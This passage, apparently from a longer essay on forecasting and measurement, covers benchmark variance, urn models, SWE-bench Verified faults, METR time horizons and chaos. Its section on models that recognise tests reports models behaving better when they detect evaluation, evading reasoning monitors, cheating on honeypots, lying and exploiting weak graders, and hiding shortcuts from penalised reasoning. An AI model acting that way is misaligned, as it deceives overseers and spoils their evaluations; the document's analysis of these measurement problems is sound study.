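and the benchmark's figure is the average over all tasks. Take a task that the agent solved in 6 of 10 runs. Any five of those runs include a success, because there were only four failures, so pass@5 is 100%. But only 6 of the 252 ways to pick five runs consist entirely of successes, so pass^5 is 2.4%.

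DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on one try, 52.9% at least once in five tries, and 15.5% in all five. If every task had been equally hard, the last two figures would have been 88% and 0.5%. The actual figures are much closer together because some tasks are harder than others. The agent failed every try on about 47% of tasks, succeeded every time on 15.5%, and had mixed results on the remaining 37% or so. The manager can learn which cases fall into each group, so a 34.4% success rate doesn't mean that each new case has a 34.4% chance of success.

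The relevant measure depends on the use. Pass^5 matters for a customer who contacts the desk five times a year and leaves after one bad experience. A programmer with good automated tests can run an agent five times and keep whichever fix works, so the relevant measure is pass@5. The desk can't choose among attempts this way once it has paid a refund.

Run-to-run variation also makes it harder to tell whether a new version is better. If scores have standard deviation $\sigma$ and the true improvement is $\delta$, each version needs about $15.7\,\sigma^2/\delta^2$ runs for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. If $\sigma$ is 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point improvement takes 9 runs per version, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. Bjarnason and colleagues note that most researchers run each task once.

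According to Epoch AI, OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, no longer measured capability well, because some of its problems had appeared in models' training data and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. These flaws hardly affect the finding on variance, which comes from comparing repeated runs of the same agent on the same tasks.

### Luck that averages out and luck that lasts

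If chance moves weekly complaints up or down by about 14 and the effect is gone by the next week, the count for week 520 is no harder to forecast than the count for week 1. The average over a year then has a standard deviation of only $14/\sqrt{52}$, or about 2.

Now suppose the effect of each week's luck persists. Every week the underlying level of complaints rises or falls by 5 with equal probability, and the next week starts from the new level. This is a random walk. The steps are independent, so their variances add, and after $t$ weeks the standard deviation is $5\sqrt{t}$: 10 complaints after 4 weeks, 36 after a year and 114 after ten years. If complaints started at 200, a range of two standard deviations either side would include negative numbers after ten years, so the model is too simple at that horizon. But it explains why a forecast's range can keep widening even when the agents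 and their customers become no more erratic.

Early draws matter much more than late ones in a Pólya urn, whereas the early steps of a random walk matter no more than the late ones. The urn starts with one black ball and one red ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. The customer numbers of two rival firms would grow in the same way if each firm started with one customer and every newcomer joined the firm of an existing customer picked at random.

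The probability of drawing black, black, red is $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac14=\tfrac1{12}$, and that of red, black, black is $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac24$, which is also $\tfrac1{12}$. The order never matters, and the probability of $k$ black balls in $n$ draws is

$$\binom{n}{k}\frac{k!\,(n-k)!}{(n+1)!}=\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

Every possible count of black balls is equally likely. As the draws continue, the share of black balls settles, and it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 1. According to the textbook *Finite Markov chains and Monte-Carlo Methods* (2025), the first few draws largely determine where it settles.

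At the start, the standard deviation of a firm's final share is 29 percentage points. If 7 of the first 10 newcomers choose the firm, it has 8 of the 12 customers, and its expected final share is 67%, with a standard deviation of 13 points. If its share is about the same after 100 newcomers, the standard deviation is below 5 points. Starting with more customers also reduces the uncertainty. *Basic models and questions in statistical network analysis* (2016) sets out a general result which implies that two firms starting with 50 customers each will end near an even split, with a standard deviation of 5 points.

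The outcome is sensitive to how strongly popularity attracts more customers. Suppose a firm with $x$ customers attracts the next one with a probability proportional to $x^{\alpha}$, where $\alpha=1$ is the ordinary urn. *Strongly reinforced Pólya urns with graph-based competition* (2014) reports that one firm eventually gets every new customer if $\alpha$ is above 1, and that the shares even out if it is below 1. A manager who can't tell whether $\alpha$ is 0.95 or 1.05 therefore can't predict whether the market is heading for a monopoly or an even split, though either would take a very long time to appear with $\alpha$ so close to 1.

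The urn also shows that luck and hidden causes can be hard to tell apart. Suppose newcomers ignore one another and each prefers the firm with the same fixed probability, which reflects the firm's quality and was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. *Variations on Reinforced Random Walks* (2023) explains that their choices then follow exactly the same probabilities as draws from the urn. In both cases, if $k$ of the first $n$ newcomers chose the firm, the next one will choose it with probability $(k+1)/(n+2)$.

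So a forecaster can use one formula without knowing which explanation is true, but a manager who wants to change the outcome needs to know. Giving away 20 accounts in the first week would raise the firm's final share if customers copy one another, but would do nothing for later sales if they judge on quality alone. Finding out which is true would require running the history again, because the firm's own sales record, however long, fits both explanations.

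### Eight histories of one music market

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) ran several copies of the same music market in parallel. Their website, Music Lab, let visitors play, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. The researchers randomly assigned each visitor either to an independent group, who saw only the names of the bands and songs, or to one of eight "worlds", where visitors also saw how many earlier visitors to their world had downloaded each song. All counts began at zero. The researchers ran two experiments with 14,341 participants in total, about 700 in each world and 1,400 in each independent group. The first experiment showed the songs in random order. In the second, each world ranked them by its own download counts.

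In both experiments, a song's share of downloads differed more between two worlds than between two random halves of the independent group. Quality, measured by a song's popularity in the independent group, still had an effect, unlike in the urn. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but Salganik and colleagues found that almost any other result was possible.

Copying also made success more unequal. *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) measures this inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all songs do equally well and close to 1 if one song gets all the success. It was 0.28 to 0.42 in the worlds of the first experiment and 0.45 to 0.56 in those of the second, compared with 0.19 in the second experiment's independent group. With songs ranked by downloads, visitors had almost a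 50% chance of playing the top song and about a 5% chance of playing one in the middle. The differences between worlds grew by about half from the first experiment to the second, though this increase narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

A third experiment, with 2,930 older and more international participants, gave similar overall results but different hits, so knowing the audience clearly helps a forecaster to some extent. In the second experiment, whose visitors were mostly young, an acoustic ballad called "Life's Mystery" ranked in the bottom half in six of the eight worlds. In the third experiment's two worlds, it came fifth and sixth.

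Salganik and colleagues call what remains "inherent unpredictability", and say that knowing more about the songs or the participants wouldn't remove it. They are right about knowledge of the groups as a whole, since random assignment made the groups statistically alike. Someone who knew each visitor's taste and the order in which they arrived might be able to predict more, but no real forecaster has that information. The experiment also differed from a real market in that the downloads were free and more than half the participants downloaded nothing. The researchers expected social influence to be stronger outside the laboratory, where friends talk and companies advertise.

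### Rare large events

Some of the most important chance events may not appear in the record. If an event has a 1% chance of happening each year, a ten-year record will miss it 90% of the time, and a manager who relies on such a record will estimate the risk as zero. The other 10% of the time, the record will make the event look at least ten times as common as it is.

The problem is worse when events have no typical size. Suppose an incident at the desk, such as an angry post that spreads, causes at least 10 complaints, and the chance that it causes more than $x$ is $(10/x)^{1.5}$. This is a Pareto distribution, which often fits quantities such as wealth, where a few cases account for much of the total. Something like it can also arise when popular things attract more popularity and new competitors keep arriving. One incident in 50 would then exceed 136 complaints, and one in 5,000 would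 exceed about 2,900. If sizes instead followed a bell curve with the same mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 10, those figures would be 51 and 65.

A record of 50 incidents has a 36% chance of containing no incident with more than 136 complaints. The average in such a record would typically be about 22 complaints per incident, when the true average is 30, because incidents with more than 136 complaints produce over a quarter of all incident complaints in the long run. The variance of this distribution is infinite, so the usual margins of error don't apply, and neither does the earlier rule about two freak weeks in a row, which relied on Chebyshev's inequality. Pooling incidents from many firms would help, unless the firms' agents share a fault that hasn't yet appeared anywhere.

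### Repeating runs and removing chance

The manager can see how often each outcome occurs by running a task repeatedly, at least when the task is easy to repeat. The manager can also remove some of the chance with deterministic inference, which means running a model so that the same input and seed always give the same output, however busy the server is. This doesn't require temperature zero, because the software can tie each random draw to the request's own seed.

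The usual way to make a model's output repeatable is to add numbers in the same order at every level of load, which prevents the computer from using the fastest order for each batch. Thinking Machines published a version in September 2025 that ran 61.5% slower than normal. Later that month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of 34% for SGLang, a popular open-source server program, and showed that two training runs with the same settings could produce identical curves.

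Engineers have since found faster methods. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a system that generates text the fast way, then checks and corrects it only for requests that need to be repeatable. The system in *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) processes each prompt separately and then pads every batch to the same size. It handled 15% to 324% more work than the fixed-order method. In November 2026, Xin and colleagues reduced the delay to between 4% and 17% on tests where existing deterministic modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long as normal. Lost speed is therefore becoming a weak reason to accept this source of variation.

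However, Zhao and colleagues guarantee identical output only for the same model, hardware and software, so a supplier that upgrades its servers may change the agents' answers. Customers also don't repeat themselves word for word, and a slightly different message can lead a deterministic agent to take different actions.

Determinism doesn't make an agent more reliable either. If DeepSWE-preview ran with one fixed seed in an unchanging environment, it would always solve the same tasks, about a third of them, and always fail the rest, so pass@5 and pass^5 would be equal. The seed would determine which borderline tasks it solved. Retrying could help only with a different seed, and testers who used a single seed would never learn how lucky it was. Determinism is very useful for finding the cause of a bad refund, but the manager should vary the seed when making a forecast.

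Even a perfect distribution doesn't determine which outcome will occur. Suppose the manager simulates the desk's first year 1,000 times, and early reviews push complaints to about 150 a week in half the runs and about 400 in the other half. Almost none of the runs are near the average of 275. A useful forecast would give both figures with even odds, and the manager should revise it after a month of real reviews. If the desk behaves at all like the urn, that month of reviews will improve the forecast more than another thousand simulations would.

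## Checking how well the present state is measured

A month of real reviews will improve the manager's forecast only if the reviews reflect how the agents treat customers. Records can mislead because the instrument is noisy, the sample is biased, the instrument measures the wrong thing, or nobody recorded what mattered. A test for one of these faults will usually miss the others.

### A test for each fault

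Measuring the same thing twice shows how noisy an instrument is, because a noisy one gives different readings. The manager can have two people separately read the same weeks of conversations and count each week's complaints. If the differences between their counts have a standard deviation of 14 and their errors are independent, each count has an error of about $14/\sqrt{2}$, or 10, which hardly affects a yearly average.

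Noise in an input does more harm, because it makes the input look less important than it is. Suppose each extra minute of waiting really adds 10 complaints a week. If true waiting times vary between weeks with a standard deviation of 2 minutes, and the clock's errors have a standard deviation of 1 minute, the fitted effect will be only

$$10 \times \frac{2^2}{2^2+1^2} = 8.$$

A manager who relies on that figure will underestimate what shorter waits would achieve.

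Repeated readings don't reveal a bias that they all share. Suppose 3% of a firm's customers are unhappy, and the firm emails everyone a survey that unhappy customers are three times as likely to answer as other customers. About 8.5% of the replies will come from unhappy customers, and a year of replies will give the same wrong figure more precisely. The firm can find the bias by comparing the replies with a random sample. If it phones 2,500 customers picked at random, and calls back until nearly all of them answer, it can estimate the share who are unhappy with a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points.

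Construct validity is the extent to which a measure captures the concept it is meant to represent. Yan and Rahal point out that improving it may require no new data, only a better definition of the variable. To test a measure's validity, the manager can look for a situation in which the measure and the concept should diverge, so that one changes without the other. For example, the firm could rewrite the agents' instructions for tagging complaints and change nothing else. If tags fall by a third while cancellations and refund requests stay the same, the tag count partly reflected the instructions.

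Something nobody measures is the hardest to test for, but we can estimate how much is missing by comparing two incomplete lists. Suppose the agents tag 200 complaints in a week, and a search of social media finds 60, of which 40 are also tagged. The agents tagged two-thirds of the complaints found on social media. If they tagged the same share of all complaints, the total is about 300. This assumes that being on one list doesn't make a complaint more likely to be on the other. If angry customers complain in both places, as they probably do, 300 is too low.

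### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

Poor construct validity was a bigger problem for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding tasks, than run-to-run noise. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February.

OpenAI had engineers audit 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them. For 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. In one case, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", but the task description didn't mention that name, so working solutions could fail for using a different one. For another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description.

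The audit found faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems it examined, but those problems weren't a random sample, so that rate can't be applied to the whole benchmark. The audit implies that at least 82 of the 500 problems, or about 16%, were faulty. A model that failed those 82 and solved all the others would score 83.6%. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the slowdown may have had more to do with the benchmark than with the models.

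Some of the answers were also in the models' training data, because the problems come from public code that AI companies use for training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, it recalled from the software's release notes a parameter that the tests required but the description didn't clearly ask for.

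Faulty tests lower scores and leaked answers raise them, so a score can look plausible because two large errors offset each other. A forecaster also cannot safely extend the trend in scores, since part of any rise may come from models having seen more of the answers.

OpenAI advised developers to use a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the advice. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. The best models' pass rate on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, broken tasks account for at least 10 points of the 80.3%. Some broken tasks had tests too lax to catch an incomplete fix. On others, models may have guessed or remembered a hidden requirement.

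One way to prevent leaks is to ask questions that have no answer yet. Epoch AI notes that this protects ForecastBench, which asks about future events. Software tasks can't easily work this way, so OpenAI recommends having experienced developers write new ones for testing.

### How uncertain AI's time horizon is

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person needs, at which an AI system succeeds half the time. If $p$ is the system's chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, METR fits

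$$p = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $h$ is the time horizon and $\beta$ is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

In March 2026 the leading model on this measure was Claude Opus 4.6, with a horizon of about 12 hours and a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. If the horizon doubles every 4.3 months, that interval covers almost 16 months of progress. So even a forecaster who knew the growth rate exactly could be wrong by many months about when AI would reach a given level.

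According to METR (2026), the main source of uncertainty is the choice of tasks. There were only about 230, none longer than 30 hours, and this alone often makes an estimate uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. Leaving out the 15% of tasks that are public lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of that drop came from a handful of research-engineering tasks on which the model did unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks.

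The interval doesn't account for errors in the human times. METR times people on some tasks and relies on a researcher's estimate for others. It calculates that 80% of individual timed attempts are within about a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of the estimates are within a factor of 4. The longest times are likely to be too high, as the highest readings from a noisy instrument tend to be. Correcting for this would lower the leading models' horizons by about 30%, as estimated by one method, but METR considers anything from no reduction to 60% possible.

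The fitted curve can also give a better performance a shorter estimated horizon. If Opus 4.6 had succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, instead of failing at some, its estimated horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to 9. Occasional failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, and in this case the shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length.

Human time may also be a poor unit of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* concludes that the data are compatible with several growth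 paths. For steady exponential growth, it estimates a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1 months. It describes this interval as too narrow because the calculation treats the human times as exact.

METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, puts the time horizon of recent models such as GPT-6 Astra at about a working week, doubling every 3.6 months. METR has added longer tasks, but timing people on tasks that take weeks is expensive, so errors in the human times probably still matter.

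A model with a horizon of a working week may still be unable to do an employee's job for a week. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

### Models that recognise a test

Another problem with testing behaviour is that the model may be able to tell it is being tested. OpenAI uses the word "metagaming" for a model's reasoning about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored. For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company counted cases of metagaming in the model's written reasoning. A later correction to the card says that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

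GPT-6.2 Astra is harder to test than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), reports that the new model showed more signs of evaluation awareness and was better, in some tests, at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Its scores on most alignment tests were about the same as before. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores mean developers are losing ground, because tests become more misleading as models improve.

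Simple arithmetic shows when that would be right. Let $a$ be the share of tests that a model recognises, $r_{\text{test}}$ its rate of misbehaviour in those, and $r_{\text{real}}$ its rate when it takes the situation to be real. The measured rate is

$$m = a\,r_{\text{test}} + (1-a)\,r_{\text{real}}.$$

Suppose $r_{\text{test}}$ is 7% and two successive models both score 10%. If the older one recognised 80% of the tests, its $r_{\text{real}}$ was 22%. If the newer one recognised 90%, its $r_{\text{real}}$ is 37%. Assuming the models never mistake real work for a test, misbehaviour in real use has risen by two-thirds while the score has stayed the same. A developer can't do this calculation for a real model without knowing $a$. Counting signs of awareness in written reasoning gives only a rough estimate of $a$, since a model may recognise a test without writing that it has. OpenAI warns that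 metagaming may not stay legible in the reasoning as training continues.

A small experiment suggests that the gap between the two rates can be large. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a test using a honeypot, a task with a deliberate opportunity to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, cheated in 57% of runs without the line and 53% with it. The line may have worked partly as a hint to behave well, though Fable 5.1 had the same hint and its rate hardly changed.

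Across a set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, and the next-best model, Opus 5.5, cheated about 30% of the time. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary benchmark task with accidental flaws, and peralice judged that it lied, overclaimed and exploited weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5. A forecast based on the honeypots alone would have been too optimistic. The work took only a couple of days, and its author calls it very tentative.

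The manager who stages a payment outage at the desk could run into the same problem if the agents can tell it is staged. They might notice, for example, that the invented customers have tidy names and no order history. A better test would be to replay real conversations from past outages and check whether the agents treat the replayed cases as they treated similar live ones.

### How a target spoils a measure

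People often state Goodhart's law as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Its mildest form occurs even when nobody behaves badly. Suppose the manager tries many versions of the agents' instructions and keeps the one with the fewest complaint tags. If the true number of complaints and the tagging error vary independently between versions, each with a standard deviation of 10, a version with 30 fewer tags than average will typically have only 15 fewer complaints, and the other 15 will be tagging error.

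AI companies can make the same mistake with benchmarks. In Fortune (2026), Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy discussed the practice of re-running evaluations under different conditions to get higher scores. If a model's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of five runs will be about 1.7 points too high on average. They also complained that OpenAI hadn't given the number of test items in its internal hallucination benchmark for GPT-6 Astra, which readers need to calculate an error bar. A 5% hallucination rate has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points on 100 independent items and 0.2 on 10,000.

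The damage is greater when the target changes the behaviour that produces the measure. Suppose agents tag 200 of the 240 complaints each week, and the firm then starts rewarding them for low counts. Tags might fall to 100 while actual complaints fall only to 230. A manager who still assumes that agents tag five complaints in six will estimate 120 complaints, just over half the true number.

A penalty in training can make a measure unreliable in the same way. Suppose a model takes a shortcut in 40 of every 100 tasks and mentions it in its written reasoning in 30 of them. If the developer then penalises any reasoning that mentions a shortcut, the model might mention shortcuts in only 10 tasks while still taking them in 36. A developer who monitored only the written reasoning would see shortcuts fall by two-thirds, when they had actually fallen by a tenth and unmentioned shortcuts had risen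 from 10 to 26.

The obvious protection is a second measure that plays no part in training or rewards. The random phone survey could serve this purpose at the desk, as long as the agents' scores never depend on it. If the gap between the survey and the tags grew, the manager would know that the tags had stopped working.

### Poor forecasts from rich records

Measuring the environment is even harder, because it includes people. The best evidence comes from the Fragile Families Challenge. Matthew Salganik and several colleagues organised it and published the results in 2020.

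The data came from a study that followed thousands of children born in large American cities around 2000. Entrants received 12,942 variables about 4,242 families, covering the years from birth to age nine. They received six outcomes at age 15 for half the families and had to predict them for the others. The outcomes were the child's school grades, the child's perseverance, the household's material hardship, whether the family had been evicted, whether the main caregiver had lost a job, and whether the caregiver had taken part in job training. Valid entries came from 160 teams.

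The organisers scored each entry by

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2},$$

where $\hat y_i$ is the prediction for family $i$, $y_i$ is the outcome and $\bar y$ is the average in the training data. A perfect forecast scores 1, and one that gives every family the average scores 0. The best scores were about 0.2 for hardship and grades and about 0.05 for the other outcomes. A score of 0.2 reduces the typical error by only about 11% compared with the baseline, and 0.05 reduces it by about 2.5%. Simple models with four variables chosen by an expert did almost as well as the best entries.

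The size of the error depended much more on the family than on the method, so the teams usually did badly on the same families. This suggests that the teams lacked information about those families, though they may also have had too little data to learn from. To investigate, Ian Lundberg and colleagues, including Salganik, interviewed 40 of the families for a study published in 2024. They focused on school grades and compared the interviews with the survey data.

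Some errors came from events that happened after the last survey entrants could use, which was taken when the child was about nine. Others came from things that the survey left out or recorded too crudely. Lundberg and colleagues call all of this error irreducible, meaning that it can't be reduced using that survey's data.

The rest is learning error, which remains even when the relevant variables are in the data. The teams had outcomes for only 2,121 families. Ten yes-or-no facts about a family can combine in 1,024 ways, which leaves about two families per combination, so an algorithm had little chance to learn what any one combination leads to. It could learn more by assuming that the facts have simple, separate effects, but that assumption may be wrong.

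Interviewing people about the worst prediction errors is the best available way to look for causes that nobody measures, but hindsight makes it unreliable. Nearly every family can name an event that seems to explain a teenager's grades, even when the models predicted those grades well. Forty interviews can suggest what to measure next, but they can't show how much of the total error each cause produced. To find that out, researchers would have to record the suspected causes for new families and check whether including them improves the forecasts.

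Lives may not always be this hard to predict. Yan and Rahal say that newer work with administrative records and children's autobiographical essays is beginning to achieve high accuracy. They also point out that accuracy depends on the question, since predicting whether somebody will have a child is easier than predicting when. But the challenge's result should worry a manager who expects to use a large customer database to predict who will complain a year from now. Much of what leads customers to complain will happen during that year, and the database may never record it.

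### Missing records of AI use and its effects

AI companies have detailed logs but can rarely tell from them what happened after a conversation. In 2025 Kunal Handa and colleagues at Anthropic sorted about four million Claude conversations by the type of work involved, but they couldn't see what people did with the answers. The same year, Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, some of them at OpenAI, classified about 1.1 million ChatGPT messages, all from personal accounts, so their figures leave out business accounts.

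There is even less public information about agents. The *2025 AI Agent Index*, by Leon Staufer and colleagues, examined 30 widely used agents and found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 of them and none from outside tests for 23. A manager choosing among such agents would often start with no record of how they fail.

Records of the same work done without AI are getting harder to collect. In 2025 METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each of 246 tasks done by 16 experienced programmers. The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them about 20% faster. METR then began a larger study with newer tools, and in February 2026 it reported that 30% to 50% of the programmers were leaving some tasks out because they didn't want to do them without AI. These were probably the tasks on which AI helped most, so the study would underestimate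 its benefit, and METR decided to change the design.

If all the human staff leave on the day of the handover, the firm will have no human-handled conversations from the same period to compare with the agents' conversations, and it can't create that record afterwards. Nobody will then be able to tell whether a rise in complaints came from the agents or from worse products. The manager could instead send a random tenth of conversations to people. With 10,000 conversations a week and independent complaints, four weeks would usually be enough to detect a gap of about 0.7 percentage points between the two complaint rates.

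## Calculating how small errors grow

A measurement error in the starting state matters more in some systems than in others. If the manager of the customer-service desk miscounts this week's complaints by 10, a forecast for next month may also be off by about 10. In other systems, the error grows until the forecast is useless, even when the forecaster knows the rules perfectly.

In *Chance* (1908), the French mathematician Henri Poincaré gave the example of a cone balanced on its point. It will certainly fall, but a breath of air can determine which way. He thought storms were similar. Meteorologists could tell that a cyclone would form, but not where, because a difference of a tenth of a degree at one spot would change which districts it hit, and their observations weren't precise enough to detect that difference. Poincaré also saw how quickly such errors can grow. If one collision between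 gas molecules multiplies a small deviation by $A$, then $n$ collisions multiply it by $A^n$, and a molecule collides a great many times each second.

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz accidentally found the same effect in 1961, when he restarted a computer weather simulation from the middle of an earlier run. According to the American Physical Society, the computer had stored a value as 0.506127, but the printout showed 0.506, and Lorenz typed in the shorter number. The rounding error grew until the new run looked nothing like the original. Lorenz showed in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow* (1963) that small errors normally grow this way in systems that stay within bounds but never repeat themselves.

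Bounds matter because exponential growth alone doesn't make a system hard to forecast. The gap between two savings accounts that both earn 5% interest also grows exponentially, but the balances are easy to forecast because the gap stays the same percentage of the balance. A chaotic system is bounded, so the gap soon becomes as large as the system's whole range, and the forecaster can then do no better than the baseline.

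### The horizon formula

Let $\delta_0$ be the error in the starting state. While the error is small, it grows on average as

$$\delta(t) \approx \delta_0\, e^{\lambda t},$$

where $\lambda$ is the Lyapunov exponent, the average exponential rate at which two nearly identical states move apart. It is positive in a chaotic system. If the forecaster can tolerate an error of $\Delta$, the forecast stays useful until $\delta_0 e^{\lambda T} = \Delta$. Taking logarithms gives the horizon,

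$$T \approx \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}.$$

If errors grow exponentially at rate $\lambda$, dividing the starting error by ten lengthens the prediction horizon by $\ln 10/\lambda$, or about $2.3/\lambda$, however precise the instruments already were. Errors double every $\ln 2/\lambda$, so each tenfold gain in precision extends the horizon by about 3.3 doubling times. Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues conclude in *Predictability* that the horizon depends mostly on $\lambda$ and only very weakly on precision.

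Suppose that errors in forecasting the number of complaints at a customer-service desk double every four weeks. This rate is hypothetical, since nobody has measured a Lyapunov exponent for such a desk. A manager who knows the current number to within 10 complaints and can tolerate an error of 80 can forecast 12 weeks ahead, because the error reaches 80 after three doublings. Knowing the number to within 1 complaint would extend the forecast to about 25 weeks. Forecasting a full year would require knowing it to within a hundredth of a complaint.

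The formula is only a rough guide. $\lambda$ is an average over a long time, and errors may grow faster from some states than from others. It also applies only to very small errors, and larger ones usually grow more slowly.

Chaos also produces a combinatorial explosion. Starting states that a forecaster cannot distinguish by measurement lead to different histories, and the number of typical histories grows with time $t$ as $e^{ht}$. Boffetta and colleagues explain that $h$, called the Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy, is at most the sum of the system's positive Lyapunov exponents. If a system has one positive exponent and errors double at every step, a single measurement of the starting state could be compatible with as many as $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$, distinguishable histories after 50 steps.

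### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, works through an example simple enough to check by hand. A ball bounces without friction between three round disks on a flat board. Each disk has a radius $R$ of 2 cm, and the gap $L$ between disks is 5 cm.

Take two parallel paths towards a disk, a tiny distance $db_0$ apart. If a path passes at a distance $b$ from the line through the disk's centre, the ball strikes the disk at an angle $\theta$, where $b = R\sin\theta$. The two angles of impact therefore differ by $d\theta = db_0/(R\cos\theta)$, which is at least $db_0/R$. The ball leaves a disk at the same angle as it arrives, so after the bounce the two directions differ by $2\,d\theta$. When the ball has crossed the gap to the next disk, the paths are at least

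$$db_1 \ge 2L\,d\theta \ge \frac{2L}{R}\,db_0 = 5\,db_0$$

apart. Each bounce multiplies the uncertainty by at least five. If it starts at $10^{-10}$ metres, about the width of an atom, then after 12 bounces it has grown by a factor of $5^{12}$, or about 244 million, to 2.4 cm. That is more than a disk's radius, so one path could hit the middle of a disk while the other missed it completely.

With a starting error of a micrometre, 10,000 times an atom's width, the forecaster would still get about six bounces. Heninger says that quantum mechanics rules out a starting precision finer than an atom's width, but this limit is too strict for something as heavy as a pinball. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle limits how precisely position and momentum can be fixed together. For an 80-gram ball moving at a metre per second, the best compromise between the two is an error of about $10^{-17}$ metres,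 which would allow about 22 bounces. No engineer could come close to that precision, and although it is ten million times finer than an atom's width, it would add only ten bounces.

Even so, some people are much better at pinball than others. Heninger explains that professional players catch the ball on the flippers and aim it up ramps that lead back to the flippers, which keeps it away from the parts of the board where its motion is chaotic.

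### When better instruments stop helping

According to the horizon formula, a forecaster can always predict further ahead by measuring more precisely. In 1966 Jule Charney and colleagues estimated that errors in a simulated atmosphere doubled every five days. At that rate, an error that started at an eighth of the tolerable size would reach it after three doublings, or 15 days. Measuring ten times more precisely would add more than 16 days.

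Lorenz (1969), in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, proposed that for some fluids, better measurements can't extend forecasts beyond a certain time. In such a fluid, errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large ones. A better instrument removes errors from the larger eddies, but errors remain in the smaller ones and quickly spread to the larger ones.

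The finite limit follows from letting the growth rate depend on the size of the error. *An extension of the Lyapunov analysis for the predictability problem* gives the general formula

$$T = \int_{\delta_0}^{\Delta} \frac{d\ln\delta}{\lambda(\delta)},$$

which reduces to the earlier one when $\lambda$ is constant. For strong three-dimensional turbulence, *Predictability in the large* finds that $\lambda(\delta)$ is proportional to $1/\delta^2$. Writing it as $A/\delta^2$ and integrating gives

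$$T = \frac{\Delta^2 - \delta_0^2}{2A}.$$

As the starting error shrinks to zero, $T$ approaches a limit of $\Delta^2/2A$. Suppose this limit is 14 days. A forecaster whose starting error is a tenth of the tolerable error already gets 99% of that time. Reducing the starting error tenfold adds about three hours and twenty minutes, and a second tenfold reduction adds two minutes.

The atmosphere may not behave like this. In a real fluid, viscosity smooths out the smallest eddies, so the scaling can't continue to ever smaller sizes. *The real butterfly effect* (2014) says that nobody has established whether the standard equations of fluid motion have such a barrier, but it finds evidence of something close to one in atmospheric simulations and operational forecasts, and describes the effect as intermittent. *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* reports the main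 objection to Lorenz's model: it combines an equation for two-dimensional flow with a spread of energy more typical of three-dimensional turbulence. Durran and Gingrich (2014) found that large-scale errors may often be what limits forecasts of storms and other medium-sized weather, in which case better measurements should still help.

Estimates of the limit on useful weather forecasts from more realistic models are mostly a little above two weeks. In 2019 Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated that reducing today's starting errors tenfold would extend useful forecasts in the middle latitudes to about 15 days. Other experiments give about 17 days there and more than 20 in the tropics.

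### Forecasts tuned with hindsight

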